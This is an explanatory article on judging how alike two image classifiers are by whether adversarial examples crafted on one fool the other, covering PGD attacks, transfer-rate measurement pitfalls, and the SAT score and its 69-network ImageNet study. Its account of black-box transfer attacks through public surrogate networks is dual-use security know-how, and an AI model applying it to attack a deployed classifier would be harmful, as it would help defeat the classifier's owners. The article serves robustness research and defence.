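# Measuring similarity between neural networks through adversarial transferability and loss-landscape geometry

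## What it means to call two trained networks alike

A similarity measure for neural networks takes two trained networks and returns a number for how alike they are. Accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network gets right, is a poor guide to similarity because equally accurate networks can have different weaknesses. For example, three image classifiers, A, B and C, might each get about four in five of the same photographs right. If someone alters a set of photographs very slightly so that A misclassifies them, B might also misclassify most of them while C still gets most of them right. A and B would then share a weakness that C does not have.

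Gaps of this size occur among real networks. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and admitted only networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%. In a typical pair, about 15% of the images altered to fool one network also fooled the other. They also trained a single design, ResNet-50, 21 times from different random starting weights, and between those copies the figure was about 69%. (Both percentages are geometric means, converted back from the logarithmic score in which the results appear, Similarity by Attack Transferability or SAT.)

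### Networks, losses and boundaries

A classifier is a function $f$ with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an image $x$, it returns a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images.

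With the weights fixed, the loss also changes as the image changes. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises for each pixel. Papers use "loss landscape" for both the loss as a function of the weights (in weight space) and the loss as a function of the input (in input space), but a finding about one need not hold for the other.

A classifier also divides the space of all possible images into regions where its prediction stays the same. The decision boundary is where these regions meet. If an image lies close to the boundary, a small change in the right direction is enough to alter the prediction.

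### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed. For images, it is usually a limit per pixel. Under a budget of 8/255, no colour value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps on its scale.

The simplest attacks take one step. They compute the input gradient at the original image and move every pixel by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is cheap but crude, because the gradient at the starting point may be a bad guide to the loss further out. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh before each of them:

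$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, and the projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ returns any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ to that limit. With a single step and $\alpha = \epsilon$, the formula reduces to the one-step attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) follows what it describes as common practice, a budget $\epsilon$ of 16/255 with steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel pushed the same way every time reaches its limit in ten steps. Hwang and colleagues used 50 steps and a budget of 8/255.

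PGD requires the gradient, and therefore full access to the network under attack. An attack made with such access and tried on that same network is called a white-box attack. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network to classify them correctly. A network trained this way is called robust. It resists attacks better but is usually markedly less accurate on unaltered images, which is why Hwang and colleagues left such networks out of their main comparison.

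An attacker who cannot access one network, the target, can make adversarial examples on another, the source (many papers say surrogate), and try them on the target. Success on the target is called transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets strict conditions in which the attacker has full access to the source and no access to the target, which rules out using the target's weights, gradients or answers to trial queries. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source that fool the target.

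Szegedy and others reported transfer in 2013. Later work documented it between convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, first on MNIST's handwritten digits and then on ImageNet, according to *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021). Vision transformers instead cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), attacks transferred readily between networks of similar structure but poorly from convolutional networks to transformers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports that among transformers, patch size affects transfer more than network size does, and that transfer between those with the same patch size is extremely high.

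*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) gives an idea of how much transfer rates vary between networks. One standard attack, made on a ResNet-50, succeeded 91.7% of the time on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, and 45.1% of the time on Swin, a transformer. The rate also depended on direction, with the same attack succeeding 65.8% of the time from ResNet-50 to the convolutional network Inception-v3 and 47.5% of the time the other way.

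Training can matter more than architecture in determining whether two networks share weaknesses, so a shared architecture is not enough to call them alike. Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly between two networks of the same architecture when only one of them was robust, and could transfer more strongly between robust networks of different architectures.

### What there is to compare

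Surveys sort most similarity measures into two types. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) call a measure functional if it compares the networks' outputs on a given task, and representational if it compares the activations of their inner layers on the same inputs. Outputs are easy to match because the score for "cat" means the same thing in both networks. Inner layers are harder to match because their neurons have no shared labels and their order is arbitrary. One layer's activations may also be a rotated copy of another's, so researchers must first decide which differences to ignore.

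The coarsest way to compare two networks' outputs is by the difference in their accuracy. A finer measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which they predict different classes. Under the bounds that Klabunde and colleagues give for disagreement, two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time may disagree on no inputs, or on as many as 40% if their mistakes never coincide, so accuracy alone reveals little about disagreement. Disagreement is itself less informative when both networks are very good, because two networks with 99% accuracy can differ on at most 2% of inputs, however different they are internally. Comparing the full set of class scores adds information about confidence, but still only at the tested inputs. Two networks may give identical answers on every test photograph yet disagree when the pixel values are changed slightly.

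**Representations.** A layer's activations for $N$ inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) reduce two such tables to a similarity score. The score can reveal differences that don't show in the outputs, such as when two networks reach the same answers from different features of the image. It is less informative about what the later layers do with the activations, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks can have similar representations but different outputs, or the reverse.

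**Input gradients and decision boundaries** describe how a network responds to changes in its input, so they are the properties most closely related to adversarial attacks. Gradients take little compute, but they are noisy and describe the loss only near a given image. Researchers cannot trace the whole decision boundary of a large network, so they sample it. Testing transfer is one way to do this. An attack pushes an image across the source network's boundary, and researchers check whether the image has also crossed the target's. The test does not cover directions the attack did not take or changes that exceed its perturbation budget.

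The survey classes measures based on gradients and attacks as functional because they concern the map from input to output, although computing them generally requires access to the internals of at least one network. They rest on the assumption that similar networks have similar gradients. This assumption is reasonable, but whether gradient similarity goes along with transfer has to be tested.

**Weights and the loss around them.** Weights are hard to compare directly because swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with weights that look unrelated, and networks of different architectures have no common set of weights to compare. The shape of the loss around the weights is more informative. It includes how steeply the loss rises when the weights shift, and whether a path of low loss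 joins two trained networks of the same architecture (mode connectivity). These comparisons describe the solutions training found, and they bear on an attack only indirectly because an attack changes the input, not the weights. Weight comparisons also fall outside the survey's two main categories.

Two networks can be alike by one measure and different by another, and both results can be correct. Klabunde and colleagues report that networks trained under different conditions often develop at least partly similar representations, while changing the random seed or a single training example can substantially change a network's outputs. Yet in Hwang and colleagues' study, ResNet-50s trained from different seeds were highly vulnerable to attacks crafted against each other.

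### Why people want a score

Security is the most direct reason to measure how similar two networks are. A company may keep its classifier private but build it with a published method that someone else has used to train and release a network. Wang and colleagues argue that such public networks can stand in for private ones. Their most severe test used purifiers, defences that clean an image before a classifier receives it. Attacks made through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. The classifier was the same throughout, which isolates the purifier's contribution but makes the figure a poor estimate for systems that differ in both parts. With a trustworthy similarity score, a defender could learn which public networks put a private one at risk.

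A second use of similarity scores is choosing networks for an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. An ensemble gains little if all its members make the same mistakes. Hwang and colleagues sorted their 69 networks into ten clusters by similarity and measured how far the error of an ensemble fell below the average error of its members. The reduction was 12.58% for five networks from one cluster, 14.11% for five from five different clusters, and 14.01% for five picked at random. In this experiment, the score was therefore more useful for avoiding a bad choice than for finding an especially good one.

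Researchers also want to know how a change of design or training affects a network beyond its accuracy. In the same study, ResNet-50s trained with substantially different recipes, such as different data augmentation or supervision, had a typical transfer rate of about 26%. That lies between the 69% for networks that differed only in their random initialization and the 15% across architectures. The authors take this as evidence that architecture contributes more to diversity than training does. They acknowledge that the comparison is not clean, because networks of different architectures also differ in training.

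### There is no true similarity to check against

No general ground truth exists for the similarity of two networks, so a measure of it can't be checked the way a thermometer can be checked against the boiling point of water. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), who benchmark 24 representational measures in *ReSi*, call this a crucial problem. They attribute it to the many ways networks can differ, including accuracy, robustness, training data, and a preference for texture over shape. A measure that tracks one of these differences may miss another.

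Researchers can test a similarity measure indirectly in two ways. Grounding by prediction assumes that networks whose outputs differ should also differ in their representations, and checks whether the measure tracks the difference in outputs. However, the outputs may differ because of the final classification layer rather than the representations. In grounding by design, researchers create the difference deliberately. For example, they can train one group of networks on correct labels and another on random labels. A good measure should then score pairs within a group as more similar than pairs across groups. This test is valid only to the extent that training produced the intended difference.

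No measure did well on all six of the benchmark's tests and in all its domains. The measure that best tracked differences in class probabilities on average compares which inputs are closest to each other in the two representations, but its rank varied from 1 to 18 depending on the networks and the data. Klabunde and colleagues say in their survey that the raw scores are also hard to interpret. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.95 sounds almost identical but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees.

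Without a general standard, one can only judge a similarity measure against a purpose. The purpose here is predicting transfer, which has an observable outcome. One can make adversarial examples on the source network, run them on the target, count the failures, and compare that count with a score computed beforehand. SAT is computed from transfer rates, so it will agree with them almost by construction unless the test changes the attack, the budget or the data. Most of these scores also require access to both networks, which an attacker under the strict conditions of Wang and colleagues does not have. The likely user is the defender, who holds the target and can download the public sources. But a defender could also run the attacks directly, so a similarity score is worth having only if it takes less computation than running them, or if it also predicts transfer for attacks that nobody has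 tried yet.

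## Measuring how well attacks transfer between two networks

To measure transfer, a researcher first collects images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly. They choose an attack and a perturbation budget, run the attack on the source network, and check how often it succeeds there. They then give the altered images to the target network without further changes and count its errors. They repeat the test with the two networks swapped and report both transfer rates with their uncertainty. A shortcut at any step can make the networks look more or less alike than they are.

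### Choosing the images

Networks also make mistakes on unaltered images. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks in a study of 181 networks. The 68 ordinary ImageNet networks they targeted averaged 75.78% accuracy, so counting every wrong answer as a success gives a success rate of 24.22% with no attack. The weakest attack, SSAH, scored 25.86% with images made on ordinary source networks, and only 1.64 points of that came from the attack.

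The same problem may affect the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Six of its attacks had success rates between 36.5% and 66.5% on VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, but between 39.7% and 40.8% on an adversarially trained network. One would expect such similar rates if the adversarially trained network made most of these errors even without an attack.

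Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping only images that all the compared systems get right before the attack, usually 500 of them. Fenaux and colleagues keep all the images and report how much the attack raises the error rate. This is a net figure, because altering an image can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a few of their rises are slightly negative. It is also a share of all images, not only those the network got right before the attack. If errors rise by 33 points on a network that is 76% accurate, the attack caused errors on at least 43% of the images the network used to get right.

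For comparing many pairs, a shared set of correctly classified images is better because every transfer rate is then measured on the same images. However, the set shrinks as networks are added, and the remaining images are easy for all of them. The target networks must also classify the images correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* used 5,000 images that its seven source networks classified correctly but tested 18 targets, so errors the other eleven made on the clean images could still count as transfer.

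Correctly classified images still differ in how well attacks on them transfer. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses non-adversarial changes to separate "fragile" images from "hard" ones and reports transfer separately for each group. Two laboratories could therefore measure different transfer rates between the same two networks just by using different images.

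### Running the attack on the source

Changing the attack can change which target looks closer to the source. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, PGD images made on a ResNet-50 fooled a spiking network (one that passes information in discrete pulses) 53.80% of the time and VGG-16 40.86% of the time. LinBP, an attack that alters how gradients flow back through the source, reversed the order, with rates of 79.26% for the spiking network and 91.50% for VGG-16. A transfer rate therefore means little without the attack's loss function, budget, step size, number of steps and starting point. The exact weights matter too, because "ResNet-50" can refer to networks with different weaknesses. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* notes that the widely used torchvision library has updated its ResNet weights to more robust ones.

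Wang and colleagues prefer plain PGD for this kind of measurement. Attacks designed to transfer use extra techniques, such as transforming the image at each step, so a high transfer rate may reflect those techniques more than any similarity between the networks.

A transfer rate is informative about two networks only if the attack worked on the source. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an attack called AWT had a transfer rate of 0.0%, but it had also succeeded on 0.0% of images on its own source, so its failure to transfer is not evidence about the networks. In the same test, PGD also had a transfer rate of 0.0%, but this result is informative because PGD succeeded on 99.4% of images on the source.

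Studies also differ in whether they count images on which the attack failed to fool the source. Wang and colleagues divide the number of images that fool the target by the number attacked. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* takes only the images that fooled the source and calculates the share that also fool the target. If an attack on 500 images fools the source on 200, the target on 60, and both on 50, the first method gives 60/500, or 12%, and the second gives 50/200, or 25%. The two rates are close when the attack almost always fools the source, as it does on ordinary networks, but they can differ widely on robust ones.

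### Trying the results on the target

Attacks compute pixel values as decimals, but image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* therefore recommends saving the attacked images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG is safer because it is lossless, while JPG compression can remove part of the perturbation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, heavy JPG compression cut the success rate of ordinary PGD on a ResNet-50 from 100% to 19.4%.

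Resizing has a similar effect. Most of the networks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* take images 224 pixels wide, but Inception-v3 takes 299, so an image attacked at one size must be rescaled for the other. The paper attributes attacks' low success rates against Inception-v3 to its unusual convolutions, but rescaling could also have contributed.

Because transfer depends on direction, the researcher has to run the test both ways. In that study, PGD images made on a ResNet-50 fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 in 2.34% of cases, while images made on ViT-B/16 fooled the ResNet-50 in 10.20%. Averaging the two rates gives one number for the pair but hides the fourfold difference between them.

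### Reporting the uncertainty

A transfer rate $p$ measured on a sample of $n$ images has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 500 images and a rate of 20%, the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. Low rates need an interval suited to small counts, such as the Wilson interval. If the attack transfers on seven of 500 images, the measured rate is 1.4% and the 95% Wilson interval is about 0.7% to 2.9%. If it transfers on none of the 500, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

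When two pairs of networks are compared on the same images, the errors in their transfer estimates are correlated, because some images are easy to attack on every network. Resampling images while keeping all networks' results for each image together accounts for this.

Testing on more images does not reduce the variation between training runs, so a claim about ResNet-50s in general requires several trained copies. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a thorough design with 102 copies of VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Two copies served as sources and 100 as targets. The experiment used 100 images for each source and made 100 separate adversarial examples from each image.

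### Controls against overestimating transfer

Wang and colleagues object to the most common test, an untargeted attack (one that counts any wrong answer as success) with a budget of 16/255. They argue that a change this large can damage the content of an image, so that many networks misread it without sharing any particular weakness. They therefore make four changes:

- The main test is still untargeted but has a budget of 4/255.
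- A second test uses a targeted attack at 16/255, which succeeds only if the network predicts one specific wrong class. General damage is unlikely to produce that class.
- A third test pairs an ordinary network with a robust one of the same architecture, to see whether architecture alone explains transfer.
- All tests use the shared set of correctly classified images.

The table gives average transfer rates from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three newer ordinary networks: the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. AWT adjusts the source's weights during the attack. OPS transforms the input and was the most transferable of the seven attacks tested.

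| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

In the architecture test, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases, and images made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one in 5.6%. Across all seven attacks, no rate in either direction exceeded 6.4%.

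These figures show that the common test is very sensitive to its settings, but they are weaker evidence that image damage is the reason. A smaller budget also makes it harder to exploit a weakness that two networks really share, so the rates would fall in either case. PGD's 6.2% also shows that a perturbation can use the full 16/255 and still leave most images readable to other networks. Counting the errors caused by random noise of the same size, or by a perturbation computed for a different image, would give a better and more direct estimate of general damage.

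The near-zero targeted rates are open to dispute. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* also runs targeted attacks from a ResNet-50 at 16/255, and its best one, L2T, succeeded 41.5% of the time on a ViT and 84.3% on a Swin. Its OPS result on Swin was 24.8%, against 4.4% in Wang and colleagues' test, although the versions of Swin may differ. The number of steps could partly explain the gap. The benchmark uses 300 steps for targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues list ten for classifiers but also say they follow the benchmark's settings, so it is unclear how many they ran. AWT's white-box rate of 13.6% in the targeted test at 16/255 suggests that at least some attacks were too weak to be informative. If nearly every pair scores zero, the test can't rank the pairs by similarity.

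A budget of 4/255 doesn't guarantee low rates either. Fenaux and colleagues used it on ImageNet, and OPS attacks made on ordinary sources raised the error of 68 ordinary targets by 43.74 points on average. Many of those targets are probably closer to the sources than ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B are to a ResNet-50.

Studies agree more about robustness. In Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet tests, ordinary sources raised the error of ordinary targets by an average of 33.21 points over the nine attacks, but raised that of defended targets by only 1.70. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), using 2,000 images and the larger budget of 16, also finds ordinary sources least effective against robust targets. It reports 48.09% accuracy after the attack for that combination, a figure that must be compared with the accuracy on unaltered images to measure the attack's effect. A study that mixes ordinary and robust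 networks should therefore report the combinations separately.

### Allowing for the target's own robustness

A low transfer rate can mean that two networks have different weaknesses, or that the target resists every attack, including attacks made directly on it. Wang and colleagues use three rates to separate these cases. The white-box rate $W_t$ is the share of images on which a white-box attack on network $t$ succeeds, and $T_{s \to t}$ is the transfer rate from source $s$ to target $t$. The normalised rate divides the transfer rate by the white-box rate:

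$$N_{s \to t} = \frac{T_{s \to t}}{W_t}$$

If a transferred attack succeeds on 20% of images and a white-box attack on the same target succeeds on 40%, the normalised rate is 20/40 = 0.5. Both rates must come from the same attack, budget and images.

The next table gives Wang and colleagues' results for PGD at 4/255 between four robust networks. Rows are sources, columns are targets, and the diagonal holds the white-box rates.

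| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

The raw transfer rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B is six times the rate from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B. ViT-B is also much easier to attack directly, so the normalised rates, 0.20 and 0.10, differ only by a factor of two. Normalising hardly changes the conclusion of the earlier comparison between ordinary and robust ResNet-50s. The robust network's white-box rate was 32.2%, so the transfer rate of 0.4% becomes 0.01.

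The normalised rate still depends on the budget. From ResNet-50 to ViT-B, it rises from 0.20 to 0.54 when the budget is raised to 16/255. The normalised rate is also unstable when the white-box rate is low, because small errors in the denominator then change it a lot. It can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues also tested systems that answer questions about images. At 16/255, an attack made using one robust image encoder, TeCoA, succeeded in 34.8% of cases against another, SimCLIP, while an attack made directly on SimCLIP succeeded in 33.2%, which gives a normalised rate of 1.05.

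For ordinary networks, correcting the transfer rate by dividing it by the white-box success rate often barely changes it, because PGD fools nearly all of them almost 100% of the time in a white-box attack. Yet some ordinary networks are easier to fool than others with attacks generated on different networks.

### Separating the source, the target and the pair

The transfer rate between two networks depends on three things: how well the source's attacks transfer in general, how vulnerable the target is, and anything specific to the pair. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) scores every combination of 48 sources and 48 targets and shows all three effects. Attacks from a small PiT, a transformer, transfer well to any target, while DPN68b is always a bad source. ResNets are fairly easy targets. Scores are also higher between networks of the same family, and this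 is the effect that concerns similarity.

A simple way to separate the three is to write each rate as a sum:

$$T_{s \to t} = \mu + a_s + b_t + c_{st}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $a_s$ is how far the source's average lies above or below $\mu$, and $b_t$ is the same for the target. The remainder, $c_{st}$, is the pair effect. The following table uses invented numbers for three sources (A, B and C) and three different targets (X, Y and Z), with the pair effect in brackets.

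| Source | X | Y | Z | Source average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% (+3) | 63% (+3) | 44% (−6) | 60% |
| B | 53% (+3) | 43% (+3) | 24% (−6) | 40% |
| C | 24% (−6) | 14% (−6) | 22% (+12) | 20% |
| Target average | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

C and Z are the most similar pair in the table after adjusting for each network's average rate as a source or target. Their raw rate of 22% is one of the lowest, and on raw rates C looks like the network least similar to Z. But C is a poor source and Z a resistant target, so their averages predict only 20 + 30 − 40 = 10%, which is 12 points below the measured rate. A and X have the highest raw rate, 73%, but A is a good source for every target and X is the easiest target to fool. Their averages predict 60 + 50 − 40 = 70%, only 3 points below the measured rate.

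The pair effect is relative to the other networks in the table, so adding or removing networks changes it. If all the networks were close copies, every pair effect would be near zero, because their shared similarity would be included in the overall average. A source's average can also include some similarity, since a network that resembles most of the targets will look like a good source. Percentages can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, which distorts the sum near either limit, so repeating the calculation on a scale such as log-odds is useful.

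When the same networks serve as both sources and targets, the diagonal holds white-box rates and has to be left out. Each row then lacks a different target, so plain averages are not comparable and a least-squares fit replaces them. Wang and colleagues do not separate source and target effects, but fitting them to the transfer rates between their four robust networks gives target effects between −4.4 and +4.1 points and source effects between −1.1 and +1.6. The largest pair effect is +2.1 points, from Swin-B to ViT-B, both transformers. That pair's rate of 13.6% has a sampling margin of about 3 points, so the apparent similarity could be chance. Together, the source and target effects account for about 90% of the variation between the twelve rates, but a fit with so many free terms would account for more than half of the variation even in random numbers.

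With enough sources, one can also remove the target effect by analyzing one target at a time. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) regresses attack success on properties of the source, separately for each target and budget. The two strongest predictors are the source's smoothness, which depends on that network alone, and its similarity to the target. Sources still differ in quality when the target is fixed, and including smoothness in the regression is one way to account for this.

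## Turning transfer rates into a similarity score

A full transfer test of 69 networks produces 4,692 rates, two for each pair, because either network can be the source or the target. Grouping the networks requires one number per pair. Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), which Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2022 and published at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024, combines the two rates into a single score. It doesn't compare inner layers, so it works for networks as different as a ResNet and a transformer.

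### How to compute SAT

To score networks A and B:

1. Collect the test images that both networks classify correctly. Call this set $X_{AB}$.
2. For each image $x$ in the set, attack A to make $x_A$ and attack B to make $x_B$.
3. Give $x_B$ to A and $x_A$ to B, and count the wrong answers.
4. Divide the count by twice the number of images, multiply by 100, and take the natural logarithm.

As a formula:

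$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\ln\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbb{I}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb{I}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}\right]$$

Each $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the network gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives the correct label $y$. The small positive constant $\varepsilon_s$, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget, keeps the logarithm defined when no attack transfers.

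Suppose A and B both classify the same 4,000 images correctly. Attacks from B fool A on 1,000 of them, and attacks from A fool B on 600. That makes 1,600 errors in 8,000 trials, or 20%, so SAT is ln 20, about 3.0. The highest possible score is ln 100, about 4.6, reached when every attack transfers in both directions. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the percentage again.

SAT is logarithmic, so halving the transfer rate lowers the score by 0.69, whether the rate falls from 80% to 40% or from 4% to 2%. The logarithm separates pairs with low transfer rates more clearly, but it also magnifies the sampling error in those rates.

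The logarithm also affects averages. If one pair has a transfer rate of 5% and another has 45%, the ordinary mean is 25%. Averaging their SAT scores and converting back gives 15%, the geometric mean. A percentage converted from an average SAT score is therefore lower than the ordinary mean of the rates, unless all the rates are equal.

### What the average hides

A pair with transfer rates of 60% in one direction and 0% in the other has an average of 30% and a SAT of 3.4. A pair with 30% in both directions has the same score. From the score alone, a network's owner can't tell whether adversarial examples made on the other network ever fool it.

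The difference is likely to matter most when only one network is robust. In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks made on robust networks left ordinary ones with 26.58% accuracy, while attacks made on ordinary networks left robust ones with 48.09%. Robust networks usually make more mistakes even without an attack, so the gap in transfer is probably wider than the gap in accuracy. SAT would combine both directions into one score.

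Hwang and colleagues suggest using only one direction when adding a new network to a set that has already been scored. The researcher attacks only the new network and tests the resulting adversarial examples on the others, which avoids attacking every network again. The one-way scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the full scores, accounting for about two thirds of their variation. In two trial cases, this shortcut placed a differently trained ResNeXt-50 and a distilled DeiT-S in the same clusters as their standard versions. Both cases were easy because networks with the same architecture tend to score high with each other.

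SAT also does not remove the source and target effects described in the previous section, so a network that is easy to fool and produces attacks that transfer widely will have a high similarity score with almost every other network.

### What SAT measures about decision boundaries

Hwang and colleagues justify the score with a simplified picture of two models' decision boundaries. An ideal attack would move an image just past the source model's boundary. If the target model's boundary is in nearly the same place, the image crosses it too. Counting the attacks that fail to transfer would then measure how often the boundaries differ, but not by how much.

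PGD is not ideal in this sense because it keeps raising the loss for all its steps, so the image may end up far beyond the source's boundary and cross a target boundary that lies further on. A successful transfer therefore shows only that the target has a boundary somewhere between the original image and the altered one. The attack may also fail to transfer because the target's nearest boundary lies in another direction, even if it is as close as the source's.

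### The study of 69 ImageNet classifiers

Hwang and colleagues took their 69 networks from the PyTorch Image Models library. They limited accuracy to between 79% and 83% and left out networks trained on extra data or by distillation (learning from another network's predictions), as well as those with unusually small or large input images. They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images and 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. If the target network took images of a different size, they resized the attacked image to fit.

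The paper gives the step size only as a "learning rate" of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that equals 25.5/255, over three times the budget, so a single step would push every pixel to its limit. The 0.1 may refer to a different scale, so anyone repeating the study should check it.

The computation is manageable because an adversarial example depends only on its source network, so a researcher can attack each network once and reuse the images. Hwang and colleagues count 510,000 passes through a network for one pair, with each PGD step as one pass. At that rate, all 2,346 pairs would take about 1.2 billion passes. Reusing the images reduces the total to about 41 million, with 17 million for the attacks and 24 million for testing the images on the other networks.

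#### Which design choices matter

To find out what makes networks differ, Hwang and colleagues described each one by 13 components, such as its activation function and its type of normalisation. For every pair, they recorded which components differed and trained a regression model to predict SAT from those differences. They shuffled the values of one component at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions. A large change means the predictions depended heavily on that component.

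The base architecture (convolutional network, transformer or another general type) ranked first, followed by the input layer, which papers call the stem, and then the input image size. Depth-wise and group convolutions, which reduce computation, ranked near the bottom.

The ranking is suggestive but does not establish causes, because many components occur together. Transformers in the study, for example, typically cut the image into patches at the input and share the same normalisation and activation function, so the model can attribute an effect to any of these features. Some of the apparent effect of image size may also come from the test, because resizing an attacked image can weaken the attack. Attacking the networks at one common size, where their designs allow it, would help to check this.

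#### The ten clusters

Hwang and colleagues also grouped the networks by spectral clustering. This method treats the networks as points joined by links, with stronger links between more similar networks, and divides them into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The table summarises the ten clusters and lists some of their members.

| Cluster | Typical features | Examples |
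|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16×16 patches at the input | ViT-S, DeiT-S, ResMLP-S24 |
| 2 | 4×4 patches at the input | Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, ConvNeXt-T |
| 3 | Transformers with pooling at the input | PiT-S, XCiT-M24, TNT-S |
| 4 | Stacked 3×3 convolutions at the input, self-attention | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26 |
| 5 | As cluster 4, with attention across channels | SE-BoTNet-33, GC-ResNet-50 |
| 6 | 7×7 convolution at the input | ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DPN-107 |
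| 7 | Designs found by automated search | EfficientNet-B2, MixNet-XL |
| 8 | Stacked 3×3 convolutions at the input, group convolution | NFNet-L0, ResNeSt-50 |
| 9 | Mixed | ViT-B with 32×32 patches, HRNet-W32, RegNetX-320 |
| 10 | 7×7 convolution at the input, larger images | CSPResNet-50, NF-ResNet-50 |

Some of the clusters don't follow the usual architecture families. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, but it falls in the same cluster as Swin-T, a transformer that also starts with 4×4 patches. ViT-S and ViT-B are both plain vision transformers, but one uses 16×16 patches and the other 32×32, and they fall in different clusters. These cases fit the finding that the input layer matters and the earlier report that patch size strongly affects transfer between transformers.

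The number of clusters and their boundaries are weak evidence of natural groups among the networks. Hwang and colleagues chose ten clusters in advance, and the method returns ten whether or not such groups exist. The sharp blocks in their main plot come from the same spectral features that the algorithm used to make the clusters. In the raw SAT scores, Hwang and colleagues describe only a "weak block pattern". Cluster 9, which contains several unrelated designs, may just hold the networks that did not fit in any other cluster.

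#### Architecture and training

To compare the effects of architecture and training, Hwang and colleagues scored many copies of ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The table gives the average SAT within each group, with the geometric mean transfer rate in brackets.

| What differs between the copies | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
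| Optimisation settings, such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average score over the 69 networks with different architectures is 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of 15%. Two networks of the same design that differ only by chance score about 4.2, which makes that a useful reference point. Even at that score, almost a third of the attacks fail to transfer.

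The averages don't fully separate the effects of architecture and training. The 22 ResNet-50s with different training regimes include variants called v1c, v1d and v1s. The study lists a different input layer for the 101-layer v1c network than for the standard ResNet-101, so the 26% probably reflects some differences in architecture too. The group also includes two networks trained with about a billion unlabelled images, a kind of training that the authors excluded from the main set of 69. A cleaner experiment would be to train every combination of several architectures and several recipes, then compare the two effects directly.

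### How stable the score is

Hwang and colleagues recalculated SAT with other attacks to see whether the choice of PGD mattered. For most of these tests they used eight networks, which form 28 pairs. Scores from PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, correlated at 0.98. Scores from PatchFool, an attack designed for transformers, correlated with PGD scores at 0.91, but in that test they generated every attack from one network, ViT-S.

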